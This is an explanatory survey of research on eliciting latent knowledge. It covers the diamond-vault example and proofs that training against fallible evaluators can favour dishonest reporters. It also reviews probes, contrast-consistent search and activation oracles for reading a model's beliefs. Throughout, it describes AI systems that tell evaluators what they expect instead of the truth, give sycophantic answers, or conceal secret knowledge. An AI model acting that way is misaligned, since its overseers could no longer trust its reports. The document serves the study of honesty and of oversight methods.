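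### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports where it is.

The *evaluation simulator* ignores most of what the predictor has worked out. It infers what a person would conclude from the video and the actions alone, and gives that as its answer. Christiano and colleagues call it the human simulator, but the evaluator could also be a program or another AI system.

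Suppose that in 900 of 1,000 training cases the diamond stays where it is, and in the other 100 a thief takes it in full view or covers the lens so clumsily that anyone would notice. The evaluators judge every case correctly. The translator answers correctly every time because the predictor's internal state correctly represents where the diamond is. The simulator does too, because it gives the answers the evaluators would give. Training changes a network's weights in response to wrong answers, so it would not change either reporter.

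The developers then put the stronger AI in charge and ask about 1,000 new cases. In 20 of them, a perfect fake has replaced the diamond. The predictor has this information, but no evaluator can detect the swap.

| Cases | Who marks the answers | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training cases | evaluators, never fooled | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 new cases | someone who knows the truth | 1,000 | 980 |
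| 1,000 new cases | evaluators, fooled 20 times | 980 | 1,000 |

If the evaluators mark the new cases, they give the simulator full marks and penalise the translator for 20 correct warnings, so adding these cases to the training set would make training favour the simulator. The simulator would also have come out ahead if the evaluators had been fooled three times in the original training set, scoring 1,000 to the translator's 997. For most of their report, Christiano and colleagues assume that the training labels contain no such mistakes. Even then, the two reporters tie.

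### Proposed fixes and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works however the predictor reasons. They look for one by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" tries to describe a conceivable case where that method would produce the simulator. The rules are deliberately strict: one such case is enough to reject a method, even if the method might work in most cases.

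One proposal is to have a human operator run the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the case, since the operator knows what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, while the observers consider only three others and see nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observers gets this case wrong, while the translator gets it right. But a reporter that imitates a very patient person could check all hundred weaknesses and match the operator's labels. It would fail only when the tampering depends on something no person understands, such as an unknown fact about transistors, and the operator can't create training cases of that kind.

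Other proposals leave both reporters fitting the data and aim to penalize the simulator more heavily. A penalty on complexity might do this, because the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, while the translator needs only something like a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But as the predictor grows, the dictionary may grow too, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the predictor represents the world as individual atoms, even "how many people are in the room?" could need a very long entry. If the dictionary became more complex than the model of human reasoning, the penalty would fall more heavily on the translator.

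A penalty on computation looks more promising. The translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, while the simulator has to work out separately what a person would think. If the training questions made that work difficult enough, the translator might need less computation than the simulator however large the predictor became. The breaker replies that the questions may not be difficult enough, and that very difficult ones may not help. An encrypted message, for instance, could be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues leave this approach open for further research.

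Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains another test by comparing the reporter to someone hired to translate Chinese. To check whether the person is making up translations, the employer could play a recording in Klingon and see if they still produce a fluent translation. Developers could likewise replace the predictor with one that makes similar videos by different internal steps. A reporter that translates the original predictor's internal steps should then give nonsense answers, while a simulator, which needs only the video and the actions, would answer as before. But a simulator could pass this test by memorising the original predictor and giving nonsense answers whenever it detects a different one. This takes little memory if the predictor is simple to describe.

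Developers could also compare answers across cases. Suppose a thief hides the empty pedestal behind a fake screen in two nearly identical cases, and the screen later rips in only one of them. The simulator reports a theft only where the screen rips, which should look suspicious. To avoid this, a dishonest reporter would have to work out which comparisons people might make and keep its answers consistent across all of them. That is harder than imitating a single judgement, but the difficulty depends mainly on the people checking, so for a large enough predictor it could still take less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight", and it seems the least convincing of their counterexamples.

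They were optimistic overall. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%. In a later post for the Alignment Research Center, where the three had written the report, he gave one or two counterexamples to each of several proposals from other researchers.

### Truthfulness and honesty in a causal diagram

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this informal argument into definitions and proofs in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use *causal influence diagrams*, which show what affects what, with probabilities attached. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for the system's decisions, and diamonds for the score it receives in training. An arrow from a circle to a square means the system can see that fact when it decides, and an arrow from a circle to a diamond means the score depends on that fact.

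In the main example, an AI system answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. A diagram shows arrows running from these measurements to its answer. The reports don't include sunshine, but sunshine affects the measurements, so the system can make a reasonable guess at it. The developers can't check an answer about sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score.

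Changing the circumstances means changing the probabilities attached to some of the circles. For example, a wind gauge might jam and always show "no wind". A system is *robustly capable* if it adapts to every such change and gets the best possible expected score.

Friedl and colleagues then distinguish the true diagram of the world from the system's own version, which may be wrong. Suppose someone asks about a variable *Y* and the system answers *y*. The answer is *truthful* if *Y* really is *y*. It is *honest* if

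Pr(*Y* = *y* | what the system observes) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y*′ | what the system observes) for every other possible answer *y*′,

where the probabilities come from the system's own version. Both versions have to contain the same variables, which sets aside ontology mismatch, where the system's concepts don't correspond to people's.

An honest answer can be false because whoever gives it lacks information or has a bad model of the world. Friedl and colleagues illustrate both cases with football referees who are honest but not truthful. The first relies on assistants who are right about offside 99% of the time, and repeats their call on an occasion when they are wrong. The second has perfect assistants but wrongly thinks they have taken bribes, and so disallows a good goal.

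This definition of honesty covers only the system's best guess, which is not enough for some safety rules. If a hospital system puts the chance that a dose is harmful at 20%, its honest answer to "Is this dose harmful?" is no. An inspector enforcing a 1% limit on risk would have to ask for the probability itself, but Friedl and colleagues' definition does not cover honest reporting of probabilities.

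### When honest answers are also true

Developers can check some facts but not a system's beliefs, so it would help if training a system to be truthful also made it honest. Friedl and colleagues prove that a system's honest answers are exactly the truthful ones under two conditions. First, its observations must leave only one possible answer to the question. Second, it must be capable enough, meaning its expected score stays within a small margin of the best possible however circumstances change.

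The proof uses an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that any system this capable must have learned probabilities close to the true ones. The correct answer has a true probability of 1, so if the system's probability for it is off by at most 0.1, the system gives it at least 0.9, which makes it the system's best guess. The theorem applies to almost all environments where the best decision depends on the state of the world and the decision affects only the score. It is therefore a better fit for a system that only answers questions than for one that also operates a vault.

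Rewarding true answers encourages honesty even when the system can't always be right. If an infallible video review checks every call after the match, a referee does best by making whichever call seems most likely to be correct. But developers have no infallible way to check an AI system's answers.

### What evaluators' mistakes do

Friedl and colleagues next add an evaluator to the diagram, who rewards an answer when it matches their own best guess. The evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* if, in some training situation, the system's best guess about what the evaluator thinks differs from its best guess about the truth. Random slips don't count, because an evaluator who misjudges one case in fifty at random is still most likely to accept the true answer. But if a photo in front of the lens fools the evaluator every time, the system can learn to expect that mistake.

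If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every robustly capable system is provably dishonest, because the wrong answer scores best where the evaluator is predictably wrong. But one dishonest answer is enough to make a system dishonest under the paper's definition, so such a system could copy the evaluator's mistake about photos and be honest about everything else. The theorem also covers only systems that get the best possible score. A real network might never learn the pattern in the evaluator's mistakes, though more capable networks are more likely to, so this problem probably gets worse as systems improve.

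Their impossibility theorem assumes a better evaluator, who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. A system that always says what this evaluator believes gets a perfect score during training, just as the simulator did in the vault. If the training method is also *indifferent* between robustly capable systems, meaning that it could produce any of them for all the developers know, it may produce this evaluation simulator.

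This follows almost immediately from the definition of indifference. The proof mainly adds a precise demonstration that the simulator is one of the systems training could produce. The theorem shows that developers who reward only behaviour, and have no reason to think training favours honest systems, can't be sure of getting an honest one, even if they marked every training answer correctly. It doesn't give the probability of failing to get one, which could be one in two or one in a million. The paper's title, which says that eliciting latent knowledge is impossible, therefore claims more than the paper proves.

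Two possible solutions remain. The first is that training might favour honest systems, in which case it isn't indifferent. Developers would need evidence of this tendency, because indifference depends on what they know. They could be certain of honesty only if the tendency excluded the simulator completely. A weaker tendency would make honesty likely, which is useful but not enough to verify a rule containing the word "never". The second is to use information from inside the network, which Friedl and colleagues suggest future researchers use to give feedback during training. Building a system that only answers questions, like the proposed Scientist AI, doesn't avoid the problem by itself, since Friedl and colleagues note that their results apply to such systems too.

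### Whether ordinary training favours honesty

Christiano and colleagues write that some optimists about AI safety expect ELK to be easy in practice, and they find the basic idea plausible at first sight themselves. The predictor has already inferred what is happening, so the most natural way to answer a question may be to report it. The simulator, in contrast, also needs a model of the evaluator. This argument is weaker for language models, which already have a lot of information about what people believe because they learn from human writing.

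The best-known evidence for optimism comes from 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues, which *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes. They trained a GPT-4-level model using only the answers of a GPT-2-level model, and it recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between the two, so it had not simply copied the weaker model's mistakes. One explanation researchers have proposed is that training stops before the stronger model has fully absorbed those mistakes. If so, more training might remove the benefit. *Trust Functions* (2026) adds that models trained this way still do worse than models trained on correct answers, and that confidently wrong labels can do severe damage when the questions change.

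The type of mistake also seems to matter. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models on thousands of maths problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment gave 59% of its probability to the correct solution, compared with the 50% expected from reproducing the training data. When the errors all followed one false rule, the figure was 48.8%, so the model showed no preference for the truth. This resembles Friedl and colleagues' distinction between random and learnable mistakes, but it is only an analogy, because Krestnikov measured the probability the models gave each solution, not whether they reported what they believed.

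ELK depends more directly on whether training on easy questions carries over to hard ones. Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), Kordi, Nayak and colleagues found much less carry-over. They used the results of thousands of language models to divide each of six test sets into ten levels of difficulty, then trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. The benefit of training shrank as the gap between levels widened, and some models ended up worse than before training.

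Kordi and colleagues' result is less damaging to the optimists' case than it first appears, because their hard questions are ones that models tend to get wrong, while the hard questions in ELK are ones that people can't check. They found little connection between human measures of difficulty and difficulty for models. In ELK's vault example, the predictor already has the information that the diamond is gone, and the developers only need to get it to report this. A model that fails a hard maths question may not have the answer at all.

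Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, studied a case closer to the vault problem. They showed models a series of obviously true or obviously false statements, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", each labelled true or false. They then tested the models on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. The labelled examples fit both "say what is true" and "say what sounds true", but the two rules give different answers to the test questions. As pre-training went on, the models switched back and forth between these rules.

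The switches can be abrupt. In a related test, the answers to the example sums were 1, 2, 3, and the model had to solve the next sum instead of continuing the count. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens (pieces of text) of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady, so developers watching only those would have missed the swings. Larger models did better but showed the same instability on harder tasks.

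Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found mixed evidence. They trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time, which is impressive for two tasks with so little in common. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the figure was 67%.

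They also gave a model correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems, and added a note to each problem saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. With these notes added, most of the methods they tried for getting true answers were more than ten percentage points less accurate. An evaluator's opinion could have the same effect as the character's. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that even without such a distraction, probes trained on simple facts did poorly on harder factual tasks, whatever the wording of the prompt.

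Some experiments suggest that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) can easily bring out honesty. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) reports that fine-tuning often makes models invent answers to questions they can't answer, but that about 60 small training steps on honest examples restored much of their willingness to admit ignorance. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes a Chinese model that became much more honest after fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers used only as a control. But the improvement almost disappeared when a Chinese model rewrote Alpaca's answers, so the original data may have taught the fine-tuned model different political values instead of a general habit of honesty.

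*Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports early signs that training models to admit simple mistakes makes them more likely to confess to other wrongdoing, but calls the effect of training data on honesty "mostly an open question".

All these researchers could measure honesty or accuracy because they could check the answers independently. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that developers can't directly measure how well training carries over to a task if they can't evaluate performance on it. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could therefore fail silently until something goes badly wrong. In the vault, the translator and the simulator give different answers only in the 20 cases where nobody can see that the diamond has gone. To tell which reporter they have, the developers would need to find out how it arrives at its answers.

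## Reading beliefs from a network's activations

The translator and the simulator compute their answers differently, so their activations should differ too. Several methods try to read a model's beliefs from its activations, without relying on the model to answer honestly. Each can find a pattern in the activations that correlates with truth, at least in cases like those it was trained on. It is much harder to show that the pattern represents what the model believes.

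### Probes trained on labelled statements

The simplest method is a *linear probe*, which takes a model's activations and outputs a probability that a statement is true. To build one, researchers collect statements they can label with confidence, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They run each statement through the model and record the last token's activations at one layer. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole statement.

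For each statement this gives a list of numbers, *h*, with 4,096 entries in the mid-sized Llama model that *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* mainly examines. The probe there computes

*p* = σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *μ* is the average of the lists for all the training statements, and *w* holds one weight for each entry. The probe multiplies each entry of *h* − *μ* by its weight and adds up the results, and σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w*, but not the model, until *p* is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Since *w* picks out a direction in the space of possible activations, researchers call it a *truth direction*.

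Azaria and Mitchell's probes were small nonlinear neural networks trained on 6,084 statements about six subjects. To test whether a probe had learned something general, Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated this on a larger model with an extra set of statements about capital cities. Their probes classified between 69% and 97% of the test statements correctly, depending on the subject and layer.

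The poor results on negated statements described earlier come from the same work. Levinstein and Herrmann also made the test easier by training new probes on the test statements without the negation, plus 550 labelled negations about companies. Accuracy on negated scientific facts was at most 41% before this change and still at most 60% after it, where guessing gives 50%.

More negations in the training data would probably help, as Levinstein and Herrmann accept. But they see a deeper problem, which is that researchers can label only statements whose truth is clear to them, and for those statements many other properties coincide with truth, such as "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online". A probe that tracked one of these properties would score as well as one that tracked truth, and might score better, because some labels are wrong. For example, Azaria and Mitchell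 label as true the statement that humans have five senses, which appears in many textbooks but isn't clearly true.

A probe can also succeed by picking up on the wording of the examples. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that on public safety datasets, a classifier given only which words occur in a text can predict the labels. To address this, the paper pairs every example with another that is identical except for the few words that decide the label. This removes many shortcuts, but it can't separate truth from common opinion unless the pairs include cases where the two differ.

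### Contrast-consistent search

An inspector most needs a belief reader for questions people can't check, but those questions have no labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), a method that needs no labels. A statement and its negation can't both be true, so CCS relies on the principle that the probabilities a model gives them should add up to 1.

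The researchers turned each yes-or-no question into two statements. For "Are cats mammals?", *x⁺* is the question followed by "Yes" and *x⁻* is the question followed by "No". They ran both through the model and recorded the activations at the end of each. From every "Yes" version they subtracted the average of all the "Yes" versions, and they did the same for "No", so that the probe couldn't simply detect which word came last. They then trained a probe *p* to make this quantity, averaged over all the questions, as small as possible:

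(*p*(*x⁺*) − (1 − *p*(*x⁻*)))² + min(*p*(*x⁺*), *p*(*x⁻*))²

The consistency term, on the left, penalises pairs of probabilities that don't add up to 1. The confidence term, on the right, prevents a probe from minimising the loss by giving 0.5 to every answer, which would be perfectly consistent. If a probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total loss of 0.05.

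| *p*(*x⁺*) | *p*(*x⁻*) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows show a limitation that Levinstein and Herrmann point out. Even if the model is 60% sure of an answer, the probe lowers its loss by reporting 99%. Its output is therefore not a credence, and an inspector couldn't use it to enforce a limit such as "the risk must be below 1%". The loss also doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", since a probe with every answer reversed has the same loss. Burns and colleagues reported whichever direction gave the higher accuracy, so no probe's reported accuracy could be below 50%.

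Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers, adjusted so that neither option was favoured overall, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. Putting several wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the CCS probe was still 83.8% accurate. The model seemed to keep representing the right answers while it gave wrong ones, which is what an inspector would hope to detect.

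### Irrelevant features with a perfect score

Burns and colleagues assumed that few features of a model other than truth would be consistent in this way. But suppose a probe tracks only whether the question has an even number of letters. For even questions it gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No", and for odd questions it gives 0 to "Yes" and 1 to "No". The loss for an even question is (1 − (1 − 0))² + 0² = 0, and for an odd question it is (0 − (1 − 1))² + 0² = 0. The probe therefore gets the lowest possible loss even though it has no information about the answers.

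Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the same holds for any yes-or-no feature of the questions. A real probe's outputs approach 0 and 1 without reaching them, so its loss only approaches zero. They also proved that, under a slightly corrected loss, for any probe and any pattern of answers, there is another probe that has the same loss and gives those answers. These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a linear probe could express them. So whether CCS finds truth in practice depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

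To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of prompts about film reviews. Methods that use no labels had been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but their accuracy fell to chance when the words were added. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word perfectly. A probe trained with labels could still classify the reviews, so the activations still contained the information needed to do so.

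Another experiment used opinions, which are common in real text, unlike questions that end with "Banana". The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated her opinion of each review, which was chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the reviewer's. In a subtler version, Alice gave wrong answers only about companies, because she dislikes capitalism, and the prompt didn't state her answer to the final question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. They differed from the rest only in their random starting weights.

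Farquhar and colleagues note that, in the version with stated opinions, a probe could have been checking whether the word "positive" appeared twice rather than detecting a representation of Alice's opinion. In either case, it was not reading the model's own view of the review. They also found that CCS mostly agreed with a much simpler method, which takes the direction along which the pairs of activations differ most and ignores consistency. The logical consistency requirement, which was the whole motivation for CCS, therefore seems to have little effect on its results.

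Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on plain sentences and their negations, and its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. In the last layer, the probe gave sentences without a negation an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It had learned to detect the word "not", even though the researchers had subtracted each group's average activation to prevent this. Requiring the probe to satisfy more of the laws of probability wouldn't isolate truth either, because other properties also satisfy them. For example, the probability that a claim is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, also equals 1.

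### Harder tests of methods without labels

One attempt to repair CCS, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), deals with distracting features by sorting the pairs of activations into clusters and subtracting averages within each cluster. In a 2026 study, Canavan and colleagues tested CCS, related probes and some prompting methods under conditions that real uses would probably involve. They also tried the clustering method, but it didn't change their conclusions.

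In one condition, another feature is more prominent than truth. Besides the agreeing character already described, they tried giving one of the two maths solutions extra punctuation or a different tense. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than five percentage points, and a different tense changed it by less than two. Political content had a much larger effect. When they asked whether claims from a fact-checking website were correct, almost every method's answers matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy. The only exceptions were methods that combined many probes.

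Another condition is a lopsided training set. An inspector looking for harmful actions would probably have thousands of harmless examples and very few harmful ones, and couldn't correct the imbalance without labels. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, no method that learned from them ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time. In maths, CCS did much worse after training only on correct solutions, but about as well as usual after training only on incorrect ones, which surprised the researchers.

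They also mixed the maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no agreed truth value, so a good reader should give them a score in the middle. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, but all of them were nearly as confident about the value judgements. This could be dangerous for a rule about harm, because the reader would report a definite belief that something is harmful, or that it is harmless, when the model may have no belief either way.

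A yes-or-no probe can indicate the absence of a belief only by giving a middling score. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) proposes a probe with more than two possible outputs, combined with conformal prediction, a statistical technique for deciding when the evidence doesn't support a single answer. Such a probe fits the wording of safety rules better, because "does not believe the action is harmful" and "believes the action is safe" are different conditions.

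### One truth direction or many

If a model had a single truth direction that worked for every subject, researchers could find it using easy statements and then apply it to hard ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers a plausible reason for a language model to develop something like this. It studies a very small model trained on sequences that contain two statements, which are either both correct or both random. If the first statement is correct, the model can be confident about the second. During training, the model develops a direction that separates sequences whose first statement is true from the rest, and uses it to adjust its confidence. But a direction with this origin might represent how reliable the surrounding text is, which is not quite what the model would rely on when acting.

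The best evidence for a general direction comes from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026). They trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each using one of five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and statements about ethical behaviour. A probe's score is how often it ranks a true statement above a false one, so 0.5 is chance and a score near 0 means it almost always ranks the false one higher. Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of statement and also worked well on the other four.

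These probes failed on two kinds of lies, scoring about 0.55 on both. For sycophantic lies, the researchers asked the model science questions, then asked them again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted a lie when the model switched to the user's answer. For the second kind, they prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expected false statements. A probe trained on these dishonest-person examples scored only 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it evidently detected whether a statement went against expectations.

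When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all of these kinds together, it did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. They conclude that general truth directions exist alongside narrow ones, and that training on one kind of statement finds a mixture of the two. This is probably the best explanation for the conflicting results of earlier studies. The result is less reassuring for an inspector, because the researchers could find the general direction only after labelling examples of sycophancy, and they acknowledge that a new kind of deception might again be missing from the training data.

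Further training can also move the directions. Probes for other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before two of the Llama models were trained for chat, and 0.62 and 0.59 afterwards. Developers would at least have to recheck a probe after every update. According to *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), even checking each model once may not be enough.

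The answer also depends on which layer of the network researchers examine. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probes trained on simple statements about cities were almost perfect from the fourth of 32 layers. But between the fourth and tenth layers, they scored close to 0 on negated statements, labeling true ones false and false ones true. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. Earlier researchers had concluded from the twelfth layer that capturing truth requires two directions, one that reverses with negation and one that doesn't. The new results suggest that the model had only partly processed the sentence's meaning by that layer.

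Even in late layers, the directions stopped working when judging a statement took several steps. One task was to judge statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the activations did contain the information, but in a different direction. Similarly, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. This matters for safety rules because judging whether an action is harmful will usually take more steps than either of these tasks.

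Finally, the directions shifted when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. For simple facts, the direction found with this question was almost at right angles to the one found without it. A model choosing a drug dose hasn't been asked to assess a statement about harm, so an inspector shouldn't assume that a probe trained on such assessments will work there. All of these tests used models with at most nine billion parameters, and the results might be better with larger models.

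### Truth, common opinion and the model's belief

A probe that predicts truth could be tracking the truth, what people commonly say, or what this model believes. All three agree for most of the statements researchers use in training. Suppose the hospital system from earlier has the wrong record for a patient, one that belongs to someone else with the same name.

| Statement | True | Commonly said | Believed by the system |
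|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes |
| Humans have exactly five senses | no | yes | no, if it has learned about balance |
| This patient is allergic to penicillin | no | no | yes |

An inspector can't tell from the statement about Paris whether a probe has found the truth, the model's belief or common opinion. The statement about the senses separates common opinion from the other two. Only the mixed-up record separates truth from belief, and a probe that reads belief correctly has to give the false answer there. Researchers nearly always score probes by how often they match the truth, so in cases like this they would mark a correct reading of the model's belief as an error.

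Researchers would need labels for what a model believes to train a probe on beliefs directly. Farquhar and colleagues point out that there is no well-defined procedure for producing such labels. When Ying and colleagues collected sycophantic lies, they used the model's answer without the user's note as a practical substitute for its belief. That is reasonable for science questions, where the model had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. It wouldn't work for a model that gave the evaluator's preferred answer even without the note.

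Other people's beliefs are a bigger problem. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs may be as consistent as the model's own, and one of them could be the evaluator's. If a probe meant to detect the evaluation simulator picked out the evaluator's beliefs, it would reproduce the simulator instead.

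von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether probes follow the beliefs of a character. They had three models play people whose views contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 responses that people then reviewed. Many of the eight probes they took from earlier work failed to flag the falsehoods. The failures were worst when the true and false answers came from the same character. That comparison is the fairer one, because otherwise a probe can succeed just by noticing which character is speaking.

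As with the careless doctor, it isn't obvious whether a reader should report the model's beliefs or those of the character it is playing. If the model will act on the character's views for the rest of the conversation, those views matter for safety, even if the model would reject them outside the role. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found that probes do much worse on models that researchers have deliberately given hidden beliefs.

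### Activation oracles

Researchers have to train a new linear probe for each question they want to answer. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built on earlier, narrower versions of the idea. Their oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. They give it a prompt containing placeholder symbols and a question. After the oracle's second layer, they add the recorded activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholder positions. The oracle then answers as it would answer a question about a text.

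They trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions given to the examined model, such as what tone it should take. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, including "Is this statement true?" The rest required the oracle to predict words just before or after the ones the activations came from. This third kind needs no labels, so it can use any text. The activations came from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the examined model.

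The best results are impressive because the answers weren't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about fictional people, then gave the models only a person's name and asked the oracle for details such as that person's favourite food. It was right about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. On models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracles' training had included no activations from fine-tuned models. Still, an inspector couldn't rely on answers that are usually wrong, especially as the oracle often answers even when its confidence is low.

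In other tests, an oracle can sometimes answer well by reconstructing the original text from the activations and working out the answer from that. Any reader of the text could do the same, so the answer would reveal nothing about how the examined model interpreted it. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this problem in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They split a model's written reasoning in two and trained the oracle to answer questions about the second part using activations from the first. They chose questions that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part alone.

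This and other changes, such as reading five neighbouring layers instead of one, raised the oracle's overall score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance. They describe the gain in capability as marginal, though the answers became less vague and easier to use. The oracles still often invented details. One partial remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight replies agree. On the secret-word task this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases still had an answer. Checking a rule that contains "never" would also require dealing with the other 80.6%.

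Some failures come from the form of the answer. On a test for sycophancy, an oracle tended to answer "No" whatever the activations were, so its accuracy was 50%. But the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" ranked the cases correctly 83% of the time, so they contained useful information that was missing from its answers. Asking the oracle how sure it is doesn't help much, since *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that its stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. An oracle may also be unable to put into words something that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes such blind spots for particular concepts in fine-tuned oracles. The examined model may therefore have represented harm even if an oracle reports no sign of it.

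Researchers now ask oracles directly about beliefs. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the researchers asked an oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" They asked it with the options in both orders, because an oracle can favour whichever comes last. They trained the oracle with Karvonen and colleagues' original recipe, whose examples have labels for instructions, properties of texts and nearby words, but none for verified beliefs. The oracle therefore has to generalise from those examples to answer a question about belief, and its answer could reflect what the text suggests rather than what the model believes.

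Newer oracles read more of the network. The one in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) takes activations from every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model, and over a third of its training data concerns how the model represents its user. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no questions and answers. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers train both models together and reward them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The descriptions became more informative during training and helped AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model.

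Bauer and colleagues expect this to become a better foundation for oracles than predicting nearby words. One advantage is that a vague description earns little reward. However, a good reconstruction shows only that the description carries information about the activation. The words "this dose is harmful" might help rebuild an activation whether the model believed the claim, was considering it, or expected the user to make it.

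### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe might extract the truth from activations that the model uses quite differently, or doesn't use at all. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to forecasting share prices by predicting the opposite of whatever an uncle says. The uncle is always wrong, so the forecasts are accurate. They depend entirely on him, but they aren't what he believes, and he follows his own predictions when he buys shares.

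They adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of activations represents something. The pattern has to carry information about that thing, the system has to use the pattern, and the pattern has to be capable of being wrong. Accuracy on a test set is evidence only about the first condition. The third matters in the case of the mixed-up patient record. If the system is wrong about the allergy, the pattern should be wrong too, and the system's choices should reflect the error.

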